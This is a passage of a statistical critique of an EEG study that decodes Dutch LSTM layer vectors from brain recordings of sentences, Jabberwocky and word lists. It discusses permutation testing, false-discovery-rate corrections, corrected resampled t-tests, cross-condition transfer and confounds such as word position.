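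The equivalent for the Dutch data would be to shuffle whole sentences, pairing the eight vectors of one sentence, in their original order, with the EEG recording of another. If the researchers did split the data by word, the leak between neighbouring words would then raise the shuffled scores as well as the real ones, so the leak could no longer make a layer look significant.

But this shuffle also keeps every vector at its position. In the normal sentences, each vector would still be paired with a recording of a word from the same class, so the shuffled scores could average well above 0.5. A layer would beat them only if the decoder recovered something that varies from sentence to sentence. Hashemzadeh and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled words or items, and their significant results may not survive this stricter shuffle.

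### Fifteen tests at once

The main analysis tests five vectors in three conditions, for a total of 15 tests. If no vector has any link to the EEG, testing at the 5% level produces 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 false positives on average. If the tests were also independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%.

The traditional aim is to keep the probability of even one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, at 5%. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each test here needs a p-value of at most 0.0033. This threshold shrinks as the number of tests grows, which makes real effects very hard to detect.

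Benjamini and Hochberg's *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) proposed limiting the false discovery rate (FDR) instead of the family-wise error rate. If $R$ results are significant and $V$ of them are false positives, the FDR is the expected value of $V/R$, counted as 0 when nothing is significant. When no effect is real, every significant result is a false positive, and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the FDR is smaller, so limiting it is less strict and allows more real effects to be detected.

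Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, illustrate the difference with a drug trial in breast cancer patients that measured 18 outcomes. The trial's researchers had reported all six outcomes with p-values below 0.05 as findings. Two of the six remain significant under a procedure that limits the family-wise error rate, and four under one that limits the FDR.

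The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(m)}$, and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\, q$$

where $q$ is the chosen limit, usually 0.05. The results at that rank and all smaller ranks are significant. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure does the same with a stricter threshold:

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\cdot\frac{q}{c_m}, \qquad c_m = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \cdots + \frac1m$$

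For 15 tests, $c_m$ is 3.318. The following table applies both procedures to invented p-values.

| Rank | P-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0010046 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0067 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.0133 | 0.00402 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.0167 | 0.0050 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.0200 | 0.0060 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.0233 | 0.0070 |
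| 8 to 15 | above 0.1 | 0.0267 to 0.05 | 0.0080 to 0.0151 |

Seven results are significant without correction, five under Benjamini-Hochberg and four under Benjamini-Yekutieli. Both procedures accept every result up to the largest rank whose p-value meets its threshold, so a result can miss its own threshold and still be significant. If the two smallest of 15 p-values were 0.004 and 0.005, the smaller would miss its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.0033, but the larger would meet its threshold of 0.0067, so both would be significant.

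### Which correction to use

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR below $q$ if the tests are independent, or if they are positively dependent in a specific sense. Roughly, a high score on a test with no real effect must never make high scores on the other tests less likely. Their own procedure works for any kind of dependence.

In the Dutch study, the five vectors in each condition are compared with the same EEG, and each layer builds on the one below, so their scores probably rise and fall together. The three conditions have separate recordings. The tests therefore appear to be positively dependent, though nobody has checked this, so Benjamini-Hochberg is probably adequate. In the worst case, the FDR could reach 0.05 × 3.318, or 0.166, but Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the dependence that would cause this as bizarre and rare in practice.

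Hashemzadeh and colleagues say they used the "Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli" procedure and cite Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 paper. That paper covers both the Benjamini-Hochberg and the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedures, so readers cannot tell which one the study used.

The choice of correction affects how many shuffles the study needs. Under Benjamini-Yekutieli, the first threshold for 15 tests is 0.0010046, and the smallest p-value 1,000 shuffles can give is 0.000999. If only one layer had a real link to the EEG, it could pass only if none of the 1,000 shuffled scores reached its own. With 900 shuffles, it could not pass. Several real effects are easier to detect together, because the threshold rises with rank. Two layers that each have one shuffled score at or above their own would both pass, because their p-values of 0.001998 are just under the second threshold of 0.0020091.

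The thresholds also depend on which tests are grouped into a family. The researchers tested word vectors without context in two conditions, and all five network vectors in four analyses that mix the conditions. If all 37 tests formed one family, the first threshold would fall to 0.00032, and a lone result could pass only with at least 3,109 shuffles. If each condition formed its own family of five, the first threshold would be 0.0044.

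Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR within separate families also controls it overall if the families are large and contain some real effects. Neither requirement is clearly met here, because a family of five tests is small and no result in the Word-list condition was above chance. Putting all the tests in one family and using 10,000 shuffles would be safer.

Another method limits the family-wise error rate without a threshold formula. In each round, the researcher applies one shuffle to all five vectors of a condition and records only the highest of the 15 scores. A real score is significant if it is higher than 95% of these maxima. Because the maxima come from the data, the method accounts for dependence among the tests. It needs only about 1,000 shuffles. If one vector's shuffled scores vary much more than the others', that vector will produce most of the maxima and make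 the test needlessly strict for the rest.

### Do two layers differ?

In the Jabberwocky condition, LSTM1 and LSTM2 beat chance and LSTM3 did not. Showing that LSTM3 carries less of whatever the decoder found would require testing the difference between the layers' scores, because one score can be significant and another not when the two are almost equal. In the table of invented p-values, for example, the fourth result (0.004) passes under Benjamini-Yekutieli and the fifth (0.012) fails, but the scores behind them could be very close.

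Hashemzadeh and colleagues report no such test. They describe LSTM2 as the best layer in both conditions because its scores are highest. Their only p-values for differences (0.0006, 0.0005 and 0.0001) compare LSTM2's scores across combinations of EEG and layer vectors, and they do not name the test. If it was a permutation test, a p-value of 0.0001 would have required at least 9,999 shuffles.

A t-test over the resamples is an easy way to compare two layers, and a misleading one. Each resample gives one difference between the layers. If the average difference over $J$ resamples is $\bar d$ and the standard deviation is $s$, the usual statistic is

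$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{J}}$$

For any fixed $\bar d$ and $s$, $t$ grows with $J$. The researcher can therefore make almost any difference significant by running more resamples.

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. The differences from two resamples are correlated because they come from overlapping data. If each difference has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

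$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

More resamples shrink only the second term. Meanwhile, $s^2$ estimates not $\sigma^2$ but $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, since correlated values lie closer together. Dividing one by the other shows that the variance of the average is $s^2$ times

$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The data cannot supply a good estimate of $\rho$, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the share of the data in the test set. This turns $\rho/(1-\rho)$ into the ratio of test words to training words, and the corrected statistic is

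$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_{test}}{n_{train}}}}$$

with $J - 1$ degrees of freedom. The next table applies both formulas to LSTM2's lead over LSTM1 in the Sentence condition, which is 0.019. It assumes a standard deviation of 0.06 for the difference in one resample, and a fifth of the words in the test set, so the ratio is 0.25.

| Resamples | Usual t | P-value | Corrected t | P-value |
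|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.42 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 4.48 | 0.00001 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 7.08 | below 0.000000001 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

With the correction, extra resamples make almost no difference, and LSTM2's lead is far from significant. The real standard deviation could be smaller than 0.06, but it would have to be under 0.02 for the lead to become significant. The approximation for $\rho$ is also only a rule of thumb.

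A permutation test can also compare layers, with sentences as the unit. For each of the 80 items, the researcher computes how often pairs that include its words pass for LSTM1 and for LSTM2, over all resamples. The researcher then swaps the two layers' figures in a random selection of items, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this 10,000 times. If the swapped data rarely give a difference as large as the real one, the layers probably differ. The test is approximate because each pair usually involves two items and all items share training data, but running more resamples cannot shrink its p-value towards zero.

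Comparing conditions is harder than comparing layers. Schreiber and Krekelberg found that a classifier's accuracy rises with the correlations in the brain signal over time and space. This cannot favour one layer over another in the same condition, because both use the same recordings. But the recordings differ between conditions, so one condition may score higher simply because its signal is smoother or less noisy.

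### The same word vectors, significant in one report and not in the other

The word vectors that scored 0.55 are static, meaning that each word has one list of 300 numbers wherever it occurs. They are a useful comparison because they contain information about single words but none about context, though they do not exist for pseudo-words. The 2020 paper and Hashemzadeh's thesis of the following year report different results for the other two conditions:

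| | Paper (200 resamples) | Thesis (500 resamples) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.55, not significant | 0.56, significant |
| Word-list | 0.54, not significant | 0.535, significant |

The Word-list score became significant even though it went down, so either the null distribution became narrower or the threshold became looser. More resamples should hardly narrow the null distribution. They average out the noise from randomly dividing the words, which is only about 0.004 at 200 resamples, while the spread of chance scores is probably at least 0.016.

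If the thesis computed p-values over the resamples, increasing the resamples from 200 to 500 would shrink the p-values without adding evidence. This is only a guess, because the thesis describes the same permutation test as the paper. But Hashemzadeh gives p = 0.00001148 for the difference between the two static scores, which a permutation test could reach only with more than 87,000 shuffles, so at least that p-value probably came from a different kind of test. The thesis may also have used a different number of shuffles or corrected over a different set of tests.

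The LSTM layers' scores are the same in both reports, which is also puzzling, since 500 new random divisions should have changed at least some of the third decimals. Perhaps only the static vectors were run again, or one of the two reports gives the wrong number for the LSTM layers.

In the paper, nothing can be decoded from the EEG for scrambled word lists, but in the thesis, information about single words can be. If the thesis is right, the LSTM layers must fail on word lists partly because their vectors mix each word with a meaningless context. In the Sentence condition, the static vectors' score of 0.56 is also close to LSTM3's 0.569, so context would add little in that layer. Until someone reruns the analysis with one test and one fixed number of resamples, the Word-list result is weak evidence about what information the EEG lacks.

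### P-values from 100 shuffles

Ling, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *Exploring Temporal Sensitivity in the Brain Using Multi-timescale Language Models*, ran a larger analysis of the same kind. They decoded the vectors of an English LSTM from the EEG of 19 people who listened to a chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They trained a separate decoder for each 100-millisecond window, moving the window in 10-millisecond steps from two seconds before each word to four seconds after. Each curve they plot therefore involves 591 tests, one per window.

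Each test used only 100 shuffles, so a p-value computed by counting shuffled scores could not be below 0.0099. If the correction covered the 591 windows of one curve, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would find either no significant windows or at least 118. Under Benjamini-Yekutieli, even the loosest of the 591 thresholds is 0.0072, so no window could pass.

Ling and colleagues instead used kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each of the 100 shuffled scores and adds the curves into one smooth curve. The p-value is the area under the smooth curve to the right of the real score. It can be far smaller than 0.0099, but when the real score is above every shuffled score, it depends mostly on the highest shuffled score and the width of the bell curves.

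For example, suppose the null distribution is normal and the real score lies 3.7 standard deviations above its mean. The correct p-value is 0.00011. The highest of 100 shuffled scores typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a common rule sets the width of each bell in the smooth curve to 0.4 standard deviations. The curve then gives a p-value of about 0.000014, which is eight times too small. If the highest shuffled score lies at 3.2 instead, the curve gives about 0.001, which is ten times too large. Running 10,000 shuffles would keep the p-value from depending so heavily on one shuffled score.

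They also describe their correction as FDR "with a family-wise error rate" of 0.05, but these are different limits. If 100 windows are significant, an FDR of 0.05 allows about five of them to be false positives on average, while a family-wise error rate of 0.05 allows only a 5% chance of any false positives.

The difference matters most for the isolated results. Besides the main peak around the start of each word, the full set of LSTM vectors beat chance at a few isolated times, such as two seconds before the word and four seconds after. False discoveries are likely to be among these results. A short run of significant windows is not much more convincing, because neighbouring windows share 90 of their 100 milliseconds, so a false positive in one tends to appear in the next.

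Ling and colleagues compared LSTM units that keep context for longer with units that keep it for less time, using a permutation test that paired the two groups' scores from the same split of the data (p = 0.001). Ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation gave 100 splits, each with 720 training words and 80 test words. These splits overlap, as the Dutch resamples do. As a rough guide, Nadeau and Bengio's correction would replace 1/100 in the variance of the mean difference with 1/100 + 80/720, or 0.121, making the standard error 3.5 times larger. A difference that appeared to be seven standard errors from zero would then be only two from zero.

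## Comparing and swapping conditions to locate syntax and semantics

Hashemzadeh and colleagues compared decoding scores across three analyses to work out what information each layer of their network carries. In Analysis 1, the decoder predicts a condition's layer vectors from the EEG for that same condition. Analyses 2 and 3 mix the Sentence and Jabberwocky conditions. The items in these two conditions match word for word, so the researchers could pair the EEG for *honden* with the vector for its pseudo-word, *rorden*, or the other way round.

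| Analysis | EEG in training | EEG in testing | Vectors to predict | LSTM1 | LSTM2 | LSTM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sentence | Sentence | Sentence | 0.581 | 0.600 | 0.569 |
| 1 | Jabberwocky | Jabberwocky | Jabberwocky | 0.565 | 0.573 | – |
| 1 | Word-list | Word-list | Word-list | – | – | – |
| 2 | Sentence | Sentence | Jabberwocky | 0.573 | 0.578 | 0.560 |
| 2 | Jabberwocky | Jabberwocky | Sentence | 0.568 | – | – |
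| 3 | Sentence | Jabberwocky | Sentence | 0.571 | 0.553 | – |
| 3 | Jabberwocky | Sentence | Jabberwocky | 0.560 | – | – |

A dash marks a score that was not significantly above chance. The Embedding and Conv vectors never scored significantly above chance, and the researchers left Word-list out of Analyses 2 and 3 because it had not done so in Analysis 1. They show the non-significant scores only in charts. Some may be close to the significant ones, since in Analysis 3 LSTM2's 0.553 was significant and the static word vectors' 0.55 was not.

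### What each swap can reveal

Analysis 2 fits a new decoder to mismatched pairs. For example, the decoder learns to predict the network's vector for *rorden* from the brain's response to *honden*. If this works on held-out words, the brain's response to real sentences shares information with the network's vectors for the nonsense versions. That information is unlikely to be word meaning, since *rorden* has none. It is more likely to be grammar or something else the two versions share, such as rhythm or word position.

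Because Analysis 2 fits new weights, it can succeed even if the brain responds to grammar differently in each condition. Analysis 3 instead applies the decoder from Analysis 1, unchanged, to EEG from the other condition. If the decoder has learned that a negative voltage at certain electrodes 200 milliseconds after a word begins indicates a noun, it will recognise Jabberwocky nouns only if they produce a similar voltage at the same electrodes and time. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, describe the general method, which trains a classifier in one context and tests it in another to find out whether a brain region represents information in a form common to both.

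Analysis 3 also guards against the leak between neighbouring words that splitting the data by word would allow. Its test EEG comes from a different recording with its own drift, so drift probably doesn't explain LSTM1's scores of 0.571 and 0.560. Slow responses to a melody that both versions share would still carry over. The researchers don't say whether they kept *honden* out of the training set when *rorden* was a test word. If they didn't, the decoder could have scored well because the two words sound alike.

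A score may fall after a swap at test time because the new input lacks information that the decoder needs, or because it contains that information in an unfamiliar form. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, separated these possibilities in fMRI data by also training on the altered input. If the score still falls after this training, the information is missing or harder to use.

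The Dutch study allows the same comparison, though Hashemzadeh and colleagues don't make it. They tested two decoders on predicting Sentence vectors from Jabberwocky EEG. For LSTM2, the decoder trained on Sentence EEG scored 0.553, while the one trained on Jabberwocky EEG did not beat chance. The score of 0.553 shows that some link exists between Jabberwocky EEG and LSTM2's Sentence vectors, and that the decoder trained on Jabberwocky EEG did not find it. The researchers instead concluded from that decoder's failure that Jabberwocky EEG is not significantly correlated with the syntactic information in those vectors.

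### Transfer in blurred signals

Hashemzadeh and colleagues also conclude from Analysis 3 that the brain represents syntax in a similar form in both conditions, at least as far as LSTM1 and LSTM2 reflect it. This is hard to establish from scalp recordings because each sensor picks up a mixture of neural sources. In *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023) simulated MEG experiments in which separate sets of sources carried the information in two contexts, and still found significant transfer between the contexts. They would expect this spurious transfer in 70% of experiments with sources 50 millimetres apart, 19 participants, 1,000 trials and signals of realistic strength.

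The problem was worse when the pattern was the same in every simulated participant. Averaging over 27 listeners mostly keeps the patterns that listeners share, so the problem could affect the Dutch data. Sandhaeger and Siegel advise comparing how strong transfer is with how strong decoding is within each context, and trusting transfer more when the two are close. LSTM1 does well by this standard, scoring 0.571 and 0.560 across conditions and 0.581 and 0.565 within them. LSTM2 scored 0.600 and 0.573 within conditions, but across them it scored only 0.553 in one case and failed in the other.

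Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments*, combine four such scores into one measure:

$$SD = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{SS} + A_{JJ} - A_{SJ} - A_{JS}\right)$$

Here $A_{SJ}$ is the accuracy of a decoder trained on Sentence EEG and tested on Jabberwocky EEG, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The measure should be near zero if the two conditions encode the information similarly. For LSTM1 it is 0.0075. For LSTM2 one of the four scores is missing, but if it were 0.55, the measure would be 0.035. These figures are only a rough guide, because Chen and colleagues designed the measure for data with the same labels in both contexts (a mouse's location in a maze), whereas the Dutch decoders predict different vectors in each direction.

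### From scores to layers

The researchers infer that LSTM1 carries mainly syntax, because the Sentence and Jabberwocky conditions share grammar but not meaning, and LSTM1's scores stay between 0.560 and 0.581 whichever condition supplies the EEG and the vectors. They infer that LSTM2 carries both syntax and meaning, because it scores highest when the EEG and the vectors both come from normal sentences and loses accuracy when either comes from Jabberwocky. LSTM3 beats chance only with Sentence EEG in both training and testing, and its scores are lower, so they infer that it carries a weaker mixture of the two. The probing results seemed to support these conclusions.

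The evidence for syntax in LSTM1 is fairly good, provided that the decoder is not using word position or another shared property. It is less certain that LSTM1 lacks semantic information, because that conclusion depends on the size of small drops in accuracy. The claims about LSTM2 and LSTM3 need a closer look.

### Does LSTM2 carry meaning?

The most direct evidence is the effect of replacing Sentence vectors with Jabberwocky vectors while the EEG stays the same:

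| Layer | Sentence vectors | Jabberwocky vectors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM1 | 0.581 | 0.573 | 0.008 |
| LSTM2 | 0.600 | 0.578 | 0.022 |
| LSTM3 | 0.569 | 0.560 | 0.009 |

Hashemzadeh and colleagues report that LSTM2's fall of 0.022 is significant (p = 0.0006). But they report no test of whether it is reliably larger than LSTM1's fall of 0.008, which they would need to show that LSTM2 carries more meaning than LSTM1. Chen and colleagues also warn against comparing two separately trained decoders, because random differences between the training sets make the decoders differ, and with enough test data even a meaningless difference becomes statistically significant.

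Another pattern in the scores does support the inference. If LSTM2 leads LSTM1 because it carries meaning, its lead should shrink when meaning is absent. The lead is 0.019 with normal sentences, 0.008 when both the EEG and the vectors come from Jabberwocky, and 0.005 with Sentence EEG and Jabberwocky vectors. But these differences are tiny and come from a single network.

The main difficulty is that swapping the vectors also hurt prediction for LSTM2 when there was no meaning to lose. Jabberwocky EEG predicted Jabberwocky vectors at 0.573 but did not predict Sentence vectors above chance. If, as the researchers say, Jabberwocky EEG contains no word meaning, the swap cannot have removed any. They infer that even the syntactic information in LSTM2 must differ between the two conditions. But that difference could also explain the fall of 0.022 with Sentence EEG, so the fall is no longer evidence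 of meaning.

One reply is that meaning in the Sentence vectors acts as noise when the EEG contains only syntax. The decoder can predict the syntactic part of each vector, but the test compares whole vectors, so the semantic part lowers the score. If so, the claim that LSTM2 carries meaning could still hold. The data fit both accounts, and a network that builds poorer grammatical vectors from pseudo-words would produce similar scores.

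In Analysis 3, LSTM2's score dropped from 0.600 to 0.553 when the trained decoder received Jabberwocky EEG. The researchers attribute this drop to the missing meaning, but the decoder had no meaning to use in Analysis 2 either, and LSTM2 scored 0.578 there. Part of the drop must therefore have another cause, such as noisier EEG, a change in the brain's response pattern, or the loss of help from drift.

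### Testing for meaning directly

All of this evidence is indirect because no condition successfully isolates meaning. The word-list condition was meant to, and the evidence would have been much stronger if LSTM2 had beaten chance on it and LSTM1 had not. No LSTM layer beat chance on it, although Hashemzadeh later reported above-chance scores for static word vectors in that condition.

The existing recordings would allow another attempt. The Word-list items contain the same words as the sentences, so a researcher could pair the Sentence EEG for *honden* with the network's vector for *honden* in the scrambled list. This is Analysis 2 with Word-list vectors in place of Jabberwocky vectors. It avoids the Word-list EEG, which may be noisy, and moves most words to a different position. If LSTM2 beat chance and LSTM1 did not, the evidence that LSTM2 carries meaning would be much stronger.

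Kauf and colleagues ran this kind of test with fMRI. Ten people read 627 English sentences, and the researchers predicted the brain responses from the vectors of GPT2-XL. They kept the brain data the same and changed the sentences they gave to the model. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual responses.

| Input to the model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
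| Words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Content words mattered far more than word order or function words, and the overall pattern held when the researchers also trained on the altered sentences. The Dutch study seems to show the opposite, since replacing every content word with a pseudo-word lowered LSTM2's score by only 0.022, while scrambling the words left no score above chance. However, the methods differ too much for the results to contradict each other directly. fMRI is too slow to follow single words, and Kauf and colleagues let sentences from one passage fall in both the training and test sets, which can inflate scores. In their study, another sentence from the same passage did as well as a paraphrase, which suggests that the topic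 or timing of a passage accounts for part of what looks like sentence meaning.

### Is the Jabberwocky EEG noisier?

If the Jabberwocky recordings are noisier than the Sentence recordings, they will produce lower scores in Analysis 1 whether or not meaning matters. Some evidence for this is that Sentence EEG predicted the same Jabberwocky vectors slightly better than Jabberwocky EEG did (0.573 against 0.565 for LSTM1, and 0.578 against 0.573 for LSTM2). A weaker brain response to Jabberwocky would be one reason. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Jabberwocky sentences raise brain activity less than normal sentences do.

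In Analysis 3, LSTM2 transferred from Sentence EEG to Jabberwocky EEG but not in the other direction. Hashemzadeh and colleagues infer that noisy Jabberwocky EEG produced a less robust decoder. However, in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019) found that classifiers transferred better from noisier data to cleaner data. They simulated pairs of fMRI datasets with the same underlying pattern and different amounts of noise, and the advantage exceeded ten percentage points when the difference in noise was large.

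A simple case shows why. Suppose a decoder has to distinguish two classes of word and the brain's response is the same in both conditions. The decoder uses the difference between the two classes' average recordings as its weights. Let $d$ be the size of the true difference, $D$ the number of EEG readings per word, $n$ the number of training words, and $\sigma_{train}$ and $\sigma_{test}$ the noise in each reading. The gap between the two classes' average decoder outputs, relative to the spread within each class, is then about

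$$\frac{d^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{test}^2\, d^2 + \dfrac{4D}{n}\,\sigma_{train}^2\,\sigma_{test}^2}}$$

Swapping the two datasets leaves the second term under the root unchanged, because it contains both noise levels. The first term contains only the noise in the test data, so testing on the cleaner recordings gives the better result. With 12,800 readings and only a few hundred training words, the second term is probably much larger, so the two directions should give nearly equal results. If noise were the only cause, we would therefore expect either no asymmetry or a small one in favour of training on Jabberwocky. The study found an asymmetry in the opposite direction for both LSTM1 and LSTM2.

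Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck simulated a second cause of asymmetry, in which one dataset's informative readings are a subset of the other's. Training on the dataset with fewer informative readings transferred better than the reverse. If Jabberwocky EEG contains information about syntax and Sentence EEG contains information about both syntax and meaning, this also predicts better transfer from Jabberwocky to Sentence than the reverse.

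The decoder trained on Jabberwocky EEG and Jabberwocky vectors scored 0.573 for LSTM2 on Jabberwocky EEG, but did not beat chance when predicting the same vectors from Sentence EEG. Noise doesn't explain this result either, because if Sentence EEG were just a cleaner version of the same signal, the decoder should have scored at least as high on it. Perhaps the two conditions evoke different response patterns for the information in LSTM2, or drift within the Jabberwocky recordings raised the 0.573 score but didn't help with EEG from other recordings.

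The simulations used two-class classifiers, not ridge regression. The Dutch decoders also predicted different vectors in the two directions of transfer, which alone could produce an asymmetry. The study ran six of the eight possible combinations of training EEG, test EEG and vectors. The two missing combinations are training on Sentence EEG to predict Jabberwocky vectors and testing on Jabberwocky EEG, and training on Jabberwocky EEG to predict Sentence vectors and testing on Sentence EEG. Running all eight would let a researcher compare the two directions of transfer for the same set of vectors.

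A researcher could also measure noise directly by dividing the 27 listeners into two groups, averaging the EEG within each, and correlating the two averages word by word in each condition. If the Sentence averages agree better, the researcher could average fewer listeners for that condition until the agreement is equal, then rerun Analysis 1. Any remaining advantage for sentences would be harder to blame on noise. Such estimates are approximate. Kauf and colleagues predicted one person's fMRI responses from other people's to estimate a noise ceiling, the limit that noise places on a model's score. They got 0.32, yet their model reached 0.35 on the original sentences.

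### How secure is the ranking of the layers?

The inference also depends on the order of the layers being stable. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, checked this for a much larger network. They recorded one person reading for about 51 hours and trained a separate decoder for the input vectors and each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer. They repeated the analysis on five divisions of the text. When the decoder received one word's EEG at a time, its ability to pick out the right word within a passage peaked at layer 1 in four divisions and at layer 2 in the other, then declined steadily with depth.

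A smooth, repeatable curve over 33 sets of vectors is much less likely to arise by chance than a ranking of three sets. The Dutch study has no such curve, but retraining its network from several random starting points would show whether LSTM2 ranks first each time.

The best layer also depended on which words the decoder had to tell apart. Marquardt and colleagues used a decoder that could draw on the EEG of earlier words, and decoding peaked at layer 2 when all the candidates came from one passage and at layer 9 when they came from many. Deeper layers carry more information about the passage, which helps only when the candidates come from different passages. In the Dutch study, two randomly chosen words come from different items about 99% of the time. A high score for LSTM2 could therefore reflect information about the whole sentence, the individual word, or both. Scoring pairs from the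 same sentence separately would distinguish sentence information from word information.

Decoding scores can also differ between layers because of how each layer's vectors are arranged. If LSTM2 places nouns and verbs further apart than LSTM1 does, a decoder that recovers only word class may score higher on LSTM2, even though the EEG provides the same information in both cases. Marquardt and colleagues tested a related possibility by adding random noise to the true vectors until these artificial predictions identified words as well as the real decoder did. The artificial predictions did not reproduce the decoder's ability to track the passage, so the arrangement of the vectors did not explain that ability. For the Dutch data, a researcher could replace the EEG with a noisy code for word class and see whether LSTM2 still scores higher than LSTM1.

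Even a direct test may fail to separate neighbouring layers. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026), which compares a speech-recognition model with recordings from the surface of the brain, tested the best layer, layer 4, against each competitor across participants. Layer 4's advantage over layer 5 was not significant after correction (p = 0.22). This test is not possible in the Dutch study, because only the group average yielded above-chance scores.

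### LSTM3 and the absence of evidence

Hashemzadeh and colleagues find LSTM3 the hardest layer to explain. With Sentence EEG, its score hardly changed when Jabberwocky vectors replaced Sentence vectors (0.569 to 0.560), but prediction failed whenever Jabberwocky EEG was involved. They suggest that LSTM3 represents syntax similarly for both kinds of sentence while the brain does not. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Jabberwocky EEG did predict LSTM1 and LSTM2, unless the syntax in LSTM3 is of a different kind from the syntax in those layers.

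A weak signal in LSTM3 is a simpler explanation. Moving from Sentence to Jabberwocky in Analysis 1 lowered the score of LSTM1 by 0.016 and that of LSTM2 by 0.027. If LSTM3 lost as much, its score would fall from 0.569 to between 0.542 and 0.553, about where scores in this study stop being significant. LSTM3 could therefore carry the same kind of information as LSTM1, a little less clearly, and still fail the test. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) makes the same point about tests on groups of units within a layer, where a non-significant result may only mean that the test lacked power.

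To show that LSTM3 carries no decodable syntax in Jabberwocky, the researchers would have to rule out a true accuracy at or above some threshold. To rule out 0.55 or more, for example, they would need a measured score of about 0.52 or lower, assuming that scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.016, the lowest standard deviation consistent with the static vectors' failure.

### Scores that would have refuted the inference

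Each claim about a layer can be matched with the scores that would have counted against it:

| Claim | Scores against it | Scores found |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM1 carries syntax | Failure on Jabberwocky, or success on Word-list | Success on Jabberwocky, failure on Word-list |
| LSTM1 carries little meaning | A fall as large as LSTM2's when Jabberwocky vectors replace Sentence vectors | 0.008 against 0.022, gap not tested |
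| LSTM2 carries syntax | Failure on Jabberwocky | 0.573 |
| LSTM2 also carries meaning | No fall when Jabberwocky vectors replace Sentence vectors | A fall of 0.022, which a mismatch in syntax could also cause |
| LSTM3 carries a weaker mixture | Sentence scores at chance, or as high as LSTM2's | 0.569 |

The results could have contradicted the claims about syntax. If LSTM1 had failed on Jabberwocky, or if Embedding and Conv had succeeded in both conditions, the researchers would have had to give up the idea that a grammatical signal first appears in the LSTM layers. The test of the claim about meaning in LSTM2 was weaker, because any damage pseudo-words do to the network's vectors pushes the score in the predicted direction.

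The claim that LSTM3 carries "some syntax and/or semantic signal" ran almost no risk of being refuted. As long as LSTM3's Sentence score was above chance and below that of the other layers, the claim would have fitted a success on Jabberwocky, on Word-list, on both or on neither. The data could refute a more specific claim, such as that LSTM3 carries sentence meaning but no syntax. LSTM3's score of 0.560 on Jabberwocky vectors would already count against that.

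## Ruling out word position, sound, word form and architecture

Besides grammar, sentence and Jabberwocky items share word positions and sentence intonation, and each pseudo-word sounds like the word it replaces. A decoder could use any of these similarities to beat chance in both conditions. Part of its score could also come from the network's architecture, even before training on Dutch.

### Position

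All 160 items in the two conditions follow one pattern, so a word's position fixes its class. Hashemzadeh and colleagues raise this problem themselves. In seven of eight test pairs the two words stand at different positions, and the decoder could match them correctly by recovering where each one stood. If it only guesses on the remaining pairs, LSTM2's score of 0.600 requires an accuracy $a$ on the different-position pairs of

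$$\tfrac{7}{8}\,a + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 0.5 = 0.600, \qquad a = 0.614$$

Word position could account for the study's scores even if the decoder could tell only whether a word opens its item. Exactly one of two random words opens its item in 2 × 1/8 × 7/8, or 21.9%, of pairs. A decoder that gets those pairs right and guesses on the rest scores 0.609, which is higher than any score in the study. This is plausible because sound that follows silence tends to evoke a distinctive brain response, which is why Lo and colleagues discarded the first second of every ten-second trial. The network computes its vector for a first word from the neutral starting state, so that vector is probably distinctive too.

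Hashemzadeh and colleagues tested whether the LSTM vectors contain word position by training a classifier to predict, from the vectors of two words in the same sentence, which word came first. It was right 80% of the time. Word class explains some of this accuracy, since adjectives come early in each clause. But a classifier given only the classes of the eight analysed words would be right about 61% of the time, so the vectors must contain information beyond word class.

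The researchers therefore do not rule out position, but they argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, because the probing results show syntactic and semantic information in the layers and agree with the decoding results. But the probes show only what the vectors contain. A vector can contain information about both grammar and position, and the decoder may be using only the position.

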